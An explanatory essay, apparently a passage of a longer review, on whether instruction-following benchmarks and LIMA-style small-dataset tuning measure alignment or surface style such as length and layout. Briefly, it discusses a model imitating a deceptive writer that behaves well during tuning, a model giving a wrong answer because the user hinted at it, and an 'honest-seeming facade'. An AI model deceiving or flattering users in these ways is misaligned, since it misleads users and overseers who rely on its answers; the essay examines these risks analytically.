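# Do instruction-following benchmarks measure alignment or surface style? The evidence since LIMA

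## What LIMA claimed and what the benchmarks score

An instruction-following benchmark tests how well a language model does what a user asks. Developers use these benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, and many also report the scores as evidence of alignment, a word that can mean anything from polite, relevant answers to dependable honesty. But a score can rise because the answers became more accurate, or only because they became longer, tidier and more confident in tone.

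Much of this dispute goes back to *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"; Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presented a model tuned on only 1,000 examples. Raters often liked its answers as much as those of leading chatbots, and the team concluded that alignment mostly teaches a model style and format. That conclusion depends on what the raters' preferences measured. Since then, researchers have argued about how much data alignment takes and what the benchmarks measure, often together.

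### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model. In pretraining, its developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The base model learns many facts and skills this way, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce the answer or more questions, as on an exam sheet.

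Post-training covers every change to the parameters after pretraining, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two usual stages. One of these is instruction tuning, a form of supervised learning in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model is trained to reproduce them. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts.

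Preference optimization, the other stage, uses comparisons instead of written examples. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each response a number r, so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) predicts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

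The formula does not account for why a contractor chose an answer. A contractor who picked A because it was correct supplies the same data as one who picked it for its neat bullet points. According to Feuer and colleagues, this approach assumes without proof that a model that learns from such preferences alone will also become more accurate and less harmful.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

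Zhou and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. A base model can continue text in any style found in its training data, from forum arguments to encyclopedia entries. The style of a helpful assistant is already within that range, and on this hypothesis, post-training only steers the model to it.

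LIMA draws the corollary that, if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a developer could tune a base model well enough with "a rather small set of examples". It tests this corollary experimentally and counts the success as strong support for the hypothesis. But inferring the hypothesis from the corollary is weaker than the reverse, because a small set could succeed either because there is little to learn, as LIMA holds, or because the test does not detect what the model failed to learn. LIMA also gives no measure for "almost entirely" or for "formats", which later formal work tries to provide.

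The raters saw a prompt with two responses and marked the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. "1,000 examples suffice" therefore means that they suffice to win or tie this often in these raters' judgment. That is a finding about alignment in a demanding sense if raters choose the more correct and honest answer. If they mostly reward the look of a good answer, the finding is close to a truism, because Zhou and colleagues had picked and written their training responses to share one assistant-like style, and a model trained on a style should need few examples to do well on a test of that style. Showing that more data improves a model's mathematics doesn't refute the result about raters, because the two experiments measure different things.

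### What "alignment" means here

In LIMA's hypothesis, "alignment" means a phase of training, regardless of what that phase achieves. The word is also used for the result of that training, in at least three senses, some stricter than others.

In its most modest sense, alignment means answering as an assistant should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) treats tuned chat models as aligned and their base models as unaligned, and sets out to measure people's preference for the tuned models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) still uses the word this way. Its gold standard for a model's "alignment level" is the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, though it concedes that the site's data collection is opaque and possibly biased. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure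 fits a model to the stated preferences of particular contractors and researchers, which they do not equate with human values.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ask for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks for details it lacks. A harmless one avoids offence and declines to aid dangerous acts. Their standard for honesty is the strictest, requiring the assistant to give accurate information, to be right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and not to misrepresent what it knows or can do. They worry about an "honest-seeming facade" that a model copies from its training data, for instance by implying that it can book a flight when it can't. This worry applies directly to small curated datasets, because a model might learn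 an honest expert's manner from them without becoming more reliable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the three terms are loose, and Askell and colleagues themselves call them subtle and ambiguous.

In its strictest use, "alignment" means that a model does what people intended under any input. Askell and colleagues come close to this definition in an appendix, where they describe alignment as the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. They also consider a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to correction and carries out instructions as the humans meant them. An average score over a few hundred ordinary prompts cannot show that a model always does this, because the failures that matter may occur on inputs nobody sampled. One wrong answer does not disprove alignment in this sense either, because, they point out, a perfectly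 aligned agent can still act on a mistaken belief.

LIMA's preference results are direct evidence about alignment in the modest sense, but only partial evidence about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They provide almost no evidence about reliability across all inputs.

### Three families of test

Most of the evidence since 2023 comes from tests that score a response by someone's preference, by a program that checks its form, or against a known correct answer.

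*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval, a typical preference benchmark, works. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to the same 805 instructions. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of responses and returns a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is 100 times the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50. The judge has no reference answer, which leaves room for its biases. For example, one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9 percent when its prompt asked for brevity and 64.3 percent when it asked for detail.

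A win rate also measures a model only relative to other models. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena. Readers can tell from the rating that GPT-4 ranks above a weaker model, but not whether it makes things up 1 percent of the time or 50 percent.

IFEval is the usual example of a program-checked test. It was introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), a different Zhou from LIMA's. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one instruction that a short program can verify. These instructions come from 25 types, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a ban on commas or output in the JSON data format. Under the strict rule, a response passes an instruction if the program finds it satisfied, and passes the prompt only if it satisfies every verifiable instruction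 in it. A looser rule also accepts a response that passes after its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks are removed, so an opening like "Sure, here it is" does not cause a failure.

One published example combines the question of who built the first artificial ice rink with a limit of fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London, 1876, and passes. Any other name would also have passed, because the program checks only the word count.

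Ground-truth benchmarks check whether answers are correct. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, counts a model's final answer as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one. The style of the explanation doesn't affect the score, but the format of the answer can. If the scoring software expects a bare number and the model writes a sentence, a correct answer may be marked wrong. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* when they compared their own model rankings with published ones. On four tests that matched free text to a stored label, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, which they attributed to differences in output formatting. On the ten other shared tests, it was 0.74.

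The three families of benchmark do not seem to measure one underlying quality. Feuer and colleagues compared how four evaluations ranked eight strong models. Rankings from the two that use ground truth, LiveBench and HELM, correlated at 0.94, and rankings from the two that use preferences, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, correlated at 0.81. Correlations between a ground-truth evaluation and a preference evaluation ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. With only eight models, the exact values deserve little weight. The gap does not show which kind of evaluation is right, but it does make it unsafe to quote a score from one family as though it came from the other.

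### Style and substance

Surface style means the features of a response that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, layout and tone. Substance is what the response claims or does: whether it is correct, complete, honest and safe. Researchers can therefore test how style affects a score by rewriting a response without changing its claims, scoring it again, and attributing any change in the score to style.

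Style and content are sometimes hard to separate in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to get the smell out of gym shoes. One response says in two sentences to wash them and let them air dry, or use a deodorizer. The other gives seven bullet points with headings, from baking soda to a night in the freezer. A rater who prefers the long response may like its layout, but it also contains more advice, and readers can find a step faster in a list than in a paragraph. Another rater may prefer the short response because it takes less time to read, and neither would be wrong. To address this, the team replaced the single verdict with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, but did not rate truthfulness separately.

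Confidence is harder to classify because the same few words often convey both an assured manner, which is style, and a stated or implied probability, which is substance. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932" differ in tone, and a rater may prefer the firmer one. But they also differ in what they assert, because "I think" indicates how far to rely on the date. By Askell and colleagues' standard, a stated degree of confidence is a claim that experimenters can check over many answers.

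Format can be part of the substance when the user needs a particular one, as when another program has to read the output as JSON. It can also affect what the model gets right. In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues noticed that performance generally improved when training responses acknowledged the question before answering it. They guessed that this opening helps the model reason in steps. If so, some of what looks like style is part of how the model reaches its answer.

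### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality the test is meant to measure. It began in psychology as a standard for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review's 29 experts broke each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim its makers base on the result. Of the papers that defined their phenomenon, 47.8 percent used a definition that others would contest, and the review singles out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as its example. Only 53.4 percent of all the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The review excludes tests that companies publish without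 peer review, including some influential ones.

LIMA fits the same scheme. The phenomenon is alignment, the task is a set of 300 prompts, the metric is which of two answers raters choose, and the claim is that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining. That claim goes well beyond the metric, because raters' choices do not record whether the facts in the answers are right or when in training the model learned them.

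Ground-truth scoring does not guarantee validity either. Feuer and colleagues built a large collection of such tests and used world knowledge as a proxy for honesty. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge, and a well-informed model can still mislead. Desai and colleagues found a similar problem in BBQ, which tests social bias with short, ambiguous stories. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

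If tests measure the concepts they are named for, two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly even when they are scored differently. In the same study, Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and found that scoring by a model judge predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.53), but a shared concept did not (−0.06). When they divided the scoring methods more finely, into three formats, a shared concept did predict similar rankings (0.14), but the coefficient for a shared format was twice as large. Even safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as refusal may have several aspects, in which case weak agreement between tests would not necessarily mean the tests are bad.

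### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks for the original price of a coat that costs 80 euros after a 20 percent discount, and wants the answer in fewer than 60 words. One model's response is "100 euros, since 80 is 80 percent of 100." The other model's response has a friendly opening line, a bold heading, three bullet points explaining that 20 percent of 80 is 16 and that 80 plus 16 is 96, and a closing wish for happy shopping. The second answer is wrong, because 20 percent off 96 euros leaves 76.80 euros. The preference figures in the table are also invented, to show how much the preference depends on the judge.

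| Scoring rule | Plain answer, 100 euros | Polished answer, 96 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth: exact match | 1 | 0 |
| Program check: fewer than 60 words | 1 | 1 |
| Program check, had the user asked for three bullet points | 0 | 1 |
| Preference: judge who redoes the sum | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Preference: judge who skims | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Suppose that 1,000 examples taught a model the polished style without changing its arithmetic. Its ground-truth score would stay the same, its program-checked score might improve, and its win rate would rise with judges who skim. An error on the coat question alone would hardly affect its AlpacaEval win rate, since a single question can move that rate by at most 0.12 points. Repeated errors of this kind would lower the win rate more, but only with judges who catch them.

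The dispute is over how to interpret ground-truth scores that stay flat after tuning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and HELM could not effectively distinguish tuned models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the tuned ones. The paper attributes this to the tests, which it says miss what users value. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis can take the same result as confirmation that the knowledge was there after pretraining and tuning changed the delivery. To decide between these interpretations, researchers need tasks where tuning could plausibly add a skill, scored on whether the answer is right.

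No row of the table measures honesty. The model that wrote 96 may be unable to reverse a percentage, which would make its answer a failure of accuracy. Or it may give 100 whenever a user asks neutrally, and have written 96 because this user hinted at that figure, which would be a failure of honesty. Both cases get the same marks. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with InstructGPT, because a test of honesty has to compare what a model states with what it believes, and they had no way to read its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, and said that their two measures captured only a small part of truthfulness.

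## Small-dataset experiments judged by preference

The LIMA paper reports one preference study that compares LIMA with five other models, and several smaller tests of what the training data needs to contain. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, using supervised learning without preference optimization.

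### A thousand examples in one voice

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of the examples, half from its science, mathematics and programming sites and half from sites on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 came from wikiHow, which publishes moderated how-to articles, and 150 from a Reddit forum where users write short fiction. The team took 50 more from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 answers itself.

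For Stack Exchange, the team chose highly rated questions and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It removed links and images but kept lists and code. In the wikiHow articles, the team replaced the opening words "This article" with "The following answer". The team also gave their own answers a uniform tone and edited the 50 task examples to match.

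The selection rules therefore filtered for style as well as quality. They excluded correct two-sentence answers from Stack Exchange, no matter how many votes those answers had. The wikiHow articles average about 1,800 tokens each, so those 200 examples make up nearly half of the set's 750,000 tokens.

The researchers also used their own preferences to choose the final model. Developers often decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It usually rises when a model begins to memorize its training set. LIMA's perplexity rose, but so did ChatGPT's grades for its answers, so the team ignored perplexity. They picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, using 50 prompts set aside for that purpose.

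### The raters and the rivals

Of the 300 test prompts, 70 came from a Reddit question forum. A second group of LIMA's researchers wrote the other 230, and the paper reports "significant contact" between this group and the one that wrote the training prompts. Each model gave one answer per prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer and another model's, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one that would better satisfy their needs if they had asked the question. GPT-4 did the same task with the same instructions.

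Alpaca 65B was the team's own reproduction of a Stanford model. It had the same base model as LIMA but 52,000 training examples, whose answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The other rivals were text-davinci-003 itself (DaVinci003 in the paper) and the April 2023 versions of Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives LIMA's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| Rival | Crowd workers: win / tie / loss | GPT-4 as rater: win / tie / loss |
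|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

Only the comparison with Alpaca isolates the tuning data, because every other rival also had a different base model. LIMA's losses to GPT-4 are weak evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis, since GPT-4 may have had better pretraining. For the same reason, LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 doesn't show that OpenAI's preference optimization was wasted. That lead is also uncertain among the crowd workers, because with 300 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points between wins and losses, and the gaps with DaVinci003 and Bard are nine points each.

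GPT-4's judgments broadly matched the crowd workers' but showed larger gaps between the models. LIMA's margin over Alpaca grew from 27 points to 47, and its deficit against Claude grew from 30 to 49.

To compare raters, Zhou and colleagues scored 50 shared examples, giving one point when two raters agreed and half a point when exactly one of them marked a tie. Pairs of crowd workers reached 82 percent, crowd workers and researchers 81, and pairs of researchers 78. GPT-4 reached 78 percent with crowd workers and 79 with researchers, so they judged it on a par with human raters. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who answered at random, each marking a quarter of the examples as ties, would score about 53 percent. The team had also screened the crowd workers and kept those who agreed most. Agreement also does not show what the raters were rewarding, since two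 people who both like long answers will agree.

### Three ways to count a tie

The abstract states that LIMA's answers are "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases (18 percent wins plus 25 percent ties). By the same count, GPT-4's answers are equivalent or preferred to LIMA's in 82 percent of cases. Excluding ties, LIMA wins 18 of every 75 comparisons, or 24 percent.

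Neither figure treats the ties quite fairly. A tie meant only that neither answer was significantly better, so a rater who slightly preferred GPT-4's answer would probably have marked a tie. Cleo Nardo's blog post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023) addresses this with a simple model of how raters decide. Let X be how strongly a rater prefers LIMA's answer on a given prompt, and suppose X is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rater marks a win for LIMA if X is above a threshold ε, a loss if X is below −ε, and a tie in between.

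A win rate of 18 percent then means that (ε − μ)/σ = 0.92, and a loss rate of 57 percent means that (−ε − μ)/σ = 0.18. Adding the two equations removes ε and gives μ/σ = −0.55. A normal variable with that ratio of mean to standard deviation is positive 29 percent of the time, so raters would prefer LIMA's answer on 29 percent of prompts if they had to choose. Of the 25 points of ties, 11 would go to LIMA and 14 to GPT-4. Assuming a normal distribution has little effect on the result, since splitting the ties evenly gives 30.5 percent.

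| Rival | Wins plus ties | Wins, ties left out | Wins under the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 74% | 67% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 56% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 44% | 45% |
| Claude | 46% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 24% | 29% |

The first column shows how often a user would lose nothing significant by switching to LIMA. The last column is the better basis for assessing Zhou and colleagues' claim that simple tuning can "compete with the state of the art", and in it LIMA is well behind the two strongest models.

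### Diversity, quality and quantity

The team next varied the training data to find out why so few examples had worked. For these ablations, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on at least 2,000 examples, because training on 1,000 was less stable at that size. Each tuned model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave an average grade of 3.83. Training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions, gave 3.49, and Zhou and colleagues credit the difference to the diversity of the Stack Exchange prompts. Training on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers gave 3.33, and they attribute the difference from the filtered set to quality. But the filters also selected for length and tone, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of better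 answers from that of the preferred style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the wikiHow comparison, since the two sites differ in more than their prompts.

The grading instructions add to the problem by rewarding layout. A grade of 5 goes to answers that are highly relevant and insightful but not well organized. To earn a 6, an answer has to be easier to read "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". None of the six grade descriptions mentions correctness, though GPT-3.5 may have considered it anyway.

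The finding on quantity, which gave the paper its title, depends on the same grades. The team trained models on samples of 2,000 to 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, and the average grade stayed flat as the samples grew. All the added data came from one source, so later examples mostly repeated the kinds of question and answer the model had already seen. The paper concludes only that more data may not help unless the prompts also become more diverse. The grader was not told to check accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on 32,000 examples made the answers more accurate.

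Two smaller tests support the hypothesis more directly. In one, an early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a marketing plan with five named parts. After the team added six training examples with such constraints, the model did much better on a few prompts of this kind, including the marketing plan. No training example contained a marketing plan, so the six additions seem unlikely to have taught the model what goes into one.

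The other test measured how well LIMA could hold a conversation. All 1,000 training examples had a single question and a single answer. LIMA could still refer back to earlier turns, but in six of ten conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of turns they graded excellent rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations graded by the model's own developers are weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the drop in failures is large.

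One of the printed conversations also shows that a fluent answer can contradict itself. The version without dialogue training, playing a time traveller, writes that it would love to have seen Neil Armstrong take his famous first step on the Moon. Asked to describe the scene in more detail, it repeats the line about Armstrong, then describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out first and Armstrong following a few moments later.

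### Nardo's objections and the replies

Nardo's main complaint was that the paper included no standard benchmarks. Nardo argued that users care whether a chatbot can write working code or pass a law exam, and that a panel of raters is a poor and expensive proxy for that. A commenter replied that tests such as MMLU measure capabilities, which alignment training was very unlikely to improve. Nardo accepted that these were not alignment benchmarks and said they were only examples of using the standard test for each claim. Another commenter thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because a model may have seen the test questions in training and many tests are badly made. This commenter also pointed out that competing with GPT-4 is a much harder standard than being compared with models of similar cost.

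Both replies have some merit, but neither makes up for the missing knowledge test. LIMA's hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from, so testing the base model and the tuned model on knowledge would have been relevant even if their scores had been equal.

Nardo also objected that the team had run its 30 safety prompts only on LIMA, so readers could not tell whether 80 percent safe responses was good or bad. Nardo corrected a commenter who had assumed that the other models were tested on the same prompts, and nobody in the discussion defended the omission.

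The post then argues that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate harmful and deceptive writers as well as helpful ones. A deceptive writer can behave well through all 1,000 examples, so tuning on them can't rule such a writer out, whereas reinforcement learning might. A commenter answered that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. Nardo conceded that the LIMA paper doesn't define "sufficiently" in its corollary, and that the LIMA team might be satisfied with a model that is safe 80 percent of the time. The two sides were partly using different senses of "alignment".

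### Better data or more data

LIMA's curation took a great deal of human work. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used ChatGPT to select training examples. ChatGPT rated each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 for the accuracy of the response, and the team kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on this subset, using the same settings Stanford had used for the full set.

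GPT-4 preferred the models trained on the subset on all four test sets, which total 730 prompts. It also preferred them to models trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples, so the gain came from the selection, not from the smaller size. Three human raters compared the larger models on 160 prompts, and their majority votes gave the filtered model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses, a margin too wide to attribute to chance.

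Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of filtered data. Models trained on 9,000 filtered examples beat those trained on 6,000 or 3,000 in every collection, and matching the original Alpaca took about 6,000. LIMA's scores, by contrast, stayed flat as the data increased. One possible reason is that Alpaca's prompts are more varied than those of a single website, so each additional thousand examples adds new kinds of request. Another is that comparing two answers directly can detect differences that a six-point grade misses.

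The team then ran four tests with known answers. For the 7-billion-parameter models, filtering raised scores by 0.75 points on a reasoning test, 0.51 on a coding test and 0.16 on a reading test. On MMLU, a knowledge test, training on all 52,000 examples gave the higher score, by 2.08 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.77 at 13 billion. The team counts this as a win for filtering on three of the four tests, but the largest difference favours the unfiltered data.

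*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) compares preferences and traditional benchmarks on the same models. The team tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on LIMA's examples or on the much larger "Instruct" sets that MosaicML, the models' developer, had used for its own instruction-tuned versions. Those sets have 56,000 to 59,000 examples, many of them short answers to factual questions or to questions about a passage. The team scored every model on 34 benchmarks and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

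GPT-4's preferences and the benchmarks disagreed about which training data was better. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned 30B model to the one trained on the full Instruct set 60.7 percent of the time. At 7B the figure was 54.7 percent, which is within the range of chance. On the benchmarks, the LIMA-tuned models improved on their base models but did worse than the Instruct models, especially in reading comprehension.

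Jha and colleagues found that benchmark scores depended on whether the training examples resembled the test, and that the size of LIMA's dataset did not explain its weaker scores. A random 1,000 of the Instruct examples gave the 30B model the same benchmark performance as the full 56,200, and a random 5,000 did so for the 7B model. GPT-4's preferences, however, did depend on the number of examples. Against the LIMA-tuned 30B model, the one trained on 1,000 Instruct examples won only 20.5 percent of comparisons, and the one trained on the full set won 39.3 percent.

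Combining the small sets gave good results on both measures. A 7B model trained on 5,000 Instruct examples plus LIMA's came close to the full Instruct model on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the LIMA-tuned model 65.1 percent of the time. At 30B, with 1,000 Instruct examples plus LIMA's, GPT-4 preferred the combined model 46.7 percent of the time, which is roughly even. These results support LIMA's claim that small sets can be enough, but not that any one small set is enough for everything or that a good result with a judge carries over to other tests.

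LIMIT did not check how far length alone explained GPT-4's choices, although the LIMA-tuned models tended to write longer answers with bullet points. It also gave GPT-4 no option to declare a tie. Because of the cost, it trained each model only once, which leaves some of the smaller differences in doubt. To guard against bias from the choice of prompts, LIMIT repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from the Instruct data, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA-tuned models.

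### The thousand longest answers

If the judge rewards length and layout, a developer might skip the curation and select for length directly. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) did this with Alpaca in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They sorted its 52,000 examples by response length, kept the longest 1,000 without any quality check by a person or model, and trained Llama-2-7B on them.

Across five collections of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's examples 46.3 percent of the time and preferred LIMA's 28.3 percent, with the rest tied. The results were nearly the same with PaLM 2, a Google model, as the judge. The model won by a larger margin against one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest by the AlpaGasus method (67.7 percent to 15.8) and against one trained on all of Alpaca (72.4 to 15.2). With Llama-2-13B as the base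 model, however, the model trained on LIMA's examples won 44.3 percent to 36.2.

GPT-3.5 gave most of the longest examples a score of 3.5, well under the AlpaGasus cut-off of 4.5, and they hardly overlapped with the AlpaGasus selection. Yet when language models compared the trained chatbots, they preferred the one trained on the longest examples, so at least one of these judgments is a poor guide to quality.

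Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer responses make better training data because they contain more information and are harder to memorize, so the model has to learn how to write a good answer instead of storing the ones it has seen. As evidence, they show that the training error falls more slowly on the longest examples than on the shortest or on a random sample. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to count how many features each Alpaca text activates. The count rises closely with length (a correlation of 0.92). But a longer text nearly always touches on more things, useful or not, so the correlation is weak evidence that the additional features improve the model. The paper also says that choosing the longest examples is not always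 the better strategy.

### Quality or the judge's taste

Even if models trained on longer answers write longer answers, and judges prefer those, that is not enough to explain the comparison with LIMA. LIMA's training responses average 531 tokens, about twice the 257-token average of the longest 1,000 in Alpaca, yet the two tuned models wrote answers of similar length, 212 and 225 tokens.

The suspicion is better founded for the comparison with Alpaca and AlpaGasus, because the models trained on those sets wrote 86 and 100 tokens on average. Zhao and colleagues first tried to even out the lengths by preventing the rival models from stopping before the 150th token. The model trained on long answers still won easily, but a model forced to go on after it has finished is likely to ramble, which puts it at a disadvantage. They then used a fairer method on another base model, Mistral-7B, asking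 in the prompt for longer or shorter answers. The table compares the outcome with the ordinary results for the same models. It shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the model trained on the longest 1,000 examples.

| Rival's training data | Judge | Ordinary answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | GPT-4 | 78.8 / 11.7 / 9.5 | 56.3 / 20.5 / 23.2 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | PaLM 2 | 77.6 / 18.0 / 4.4 | 43.0 / 31.5 / 25.5 |
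| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | GPT-4 | 67.4 / 18.1 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 22.6 / 32.0 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | PaLM 2 | 68.3 / 23.7 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 33.3 / 23.9 |

The model trained on long answers stays ahead in every row of the table, but matching the lengths removes between half and three quarters of the gap between wins and losses. Some of that drop may come from the added instructions rather than from length itself, but length seems to account for a good part of the original lead. The table therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that its analyses as a whole are "conclusive evidence" that length bias does not explain the results.

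Human raters also preferred the model trained on long answers, choosing it over the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 judgments on 100 prompts. They had been told to ignore length and engaging tone. This is good evidence that Alpaca's typical answer, at about 51 tokens, is a poor example for training a chatbot. The raters did not compare the long-answer model with the LIMA-tuned model, so only judgments by GPT-4 and PaLM 2 support the claim that the longest 1,000 answers beat LIMA's curated set.

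That ranking reverses on tests with known answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Llama-2-7B model tuned on LIMA's examples scored 55.9 percent and the one tuned on the longest Alpaca examples scored 54.1, against 53.1 for the base model. Most of the difference came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On MMLU, all the tuned models stayed within about a point of the base model, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. The team left out GSM8K, the math test, because none of the models could do it.

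So the judges preferred the model that was slightly less accurate, and length does not explain why, though other aspects of style may. Zhao and colleagues observe that their models have a more engaging tone and that LIMA's sometimes repeat themselves, which is a fault and not just a matter of taste. The origin of the text could also matter, because a language model wrote Alpaca's answers, while people wrote most of LIMA's, and a model judge may favour prose that resembles its own.

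Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating style. The team had GPT-3.5 criticize each of the 1,000 longest answers and then write a better one "while preserving the same content", for instance with more detail or bullet points. Training on the rewritten answers raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 3.16 to 6.00 percent, although its responses became slightly shorter on average. Presentation would explain this near doubling if GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions, but it probably changed more than presentation, because the TruthfulQA score also rose, from 44.2 to 49.6.

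With random noise added during training, the same recipe reached 7.88 percent, ahead of Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B at 4.96 percent. Meta had used about 27,000 examples and 3 million human preference judgments. Either most of that effort was unnecessary or AlpacaEval does not measure what it achieved. The second seems at least partly true, since such training is partly meant to improve safety, which AlpacaEval does not score. Zhao and colleagues state that they did not study safety.

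Selection by length is still a standard baseline. *T-SHIRT* (2025), which proposes a more elaborate selection method, compares against it and describes as an assumption the idea that longer responses tend to be more informative. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives a reason to be careful with all such methods. Most earlier comparisons selected small datasets from limited pools. When this study selected large datasets from pools of up to millions of examples and used a wider range of evaluations, many of the proposed methods did worse than random selection.

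## Training experiments scored on correct answers

As a side check, Zhao and colleagues scored their models against known answers, and the model that the judges preferred scored slightly lower. Other teams made correct answers their main measure and varied the amount or kind of training data.

### Copies of ChatGPT

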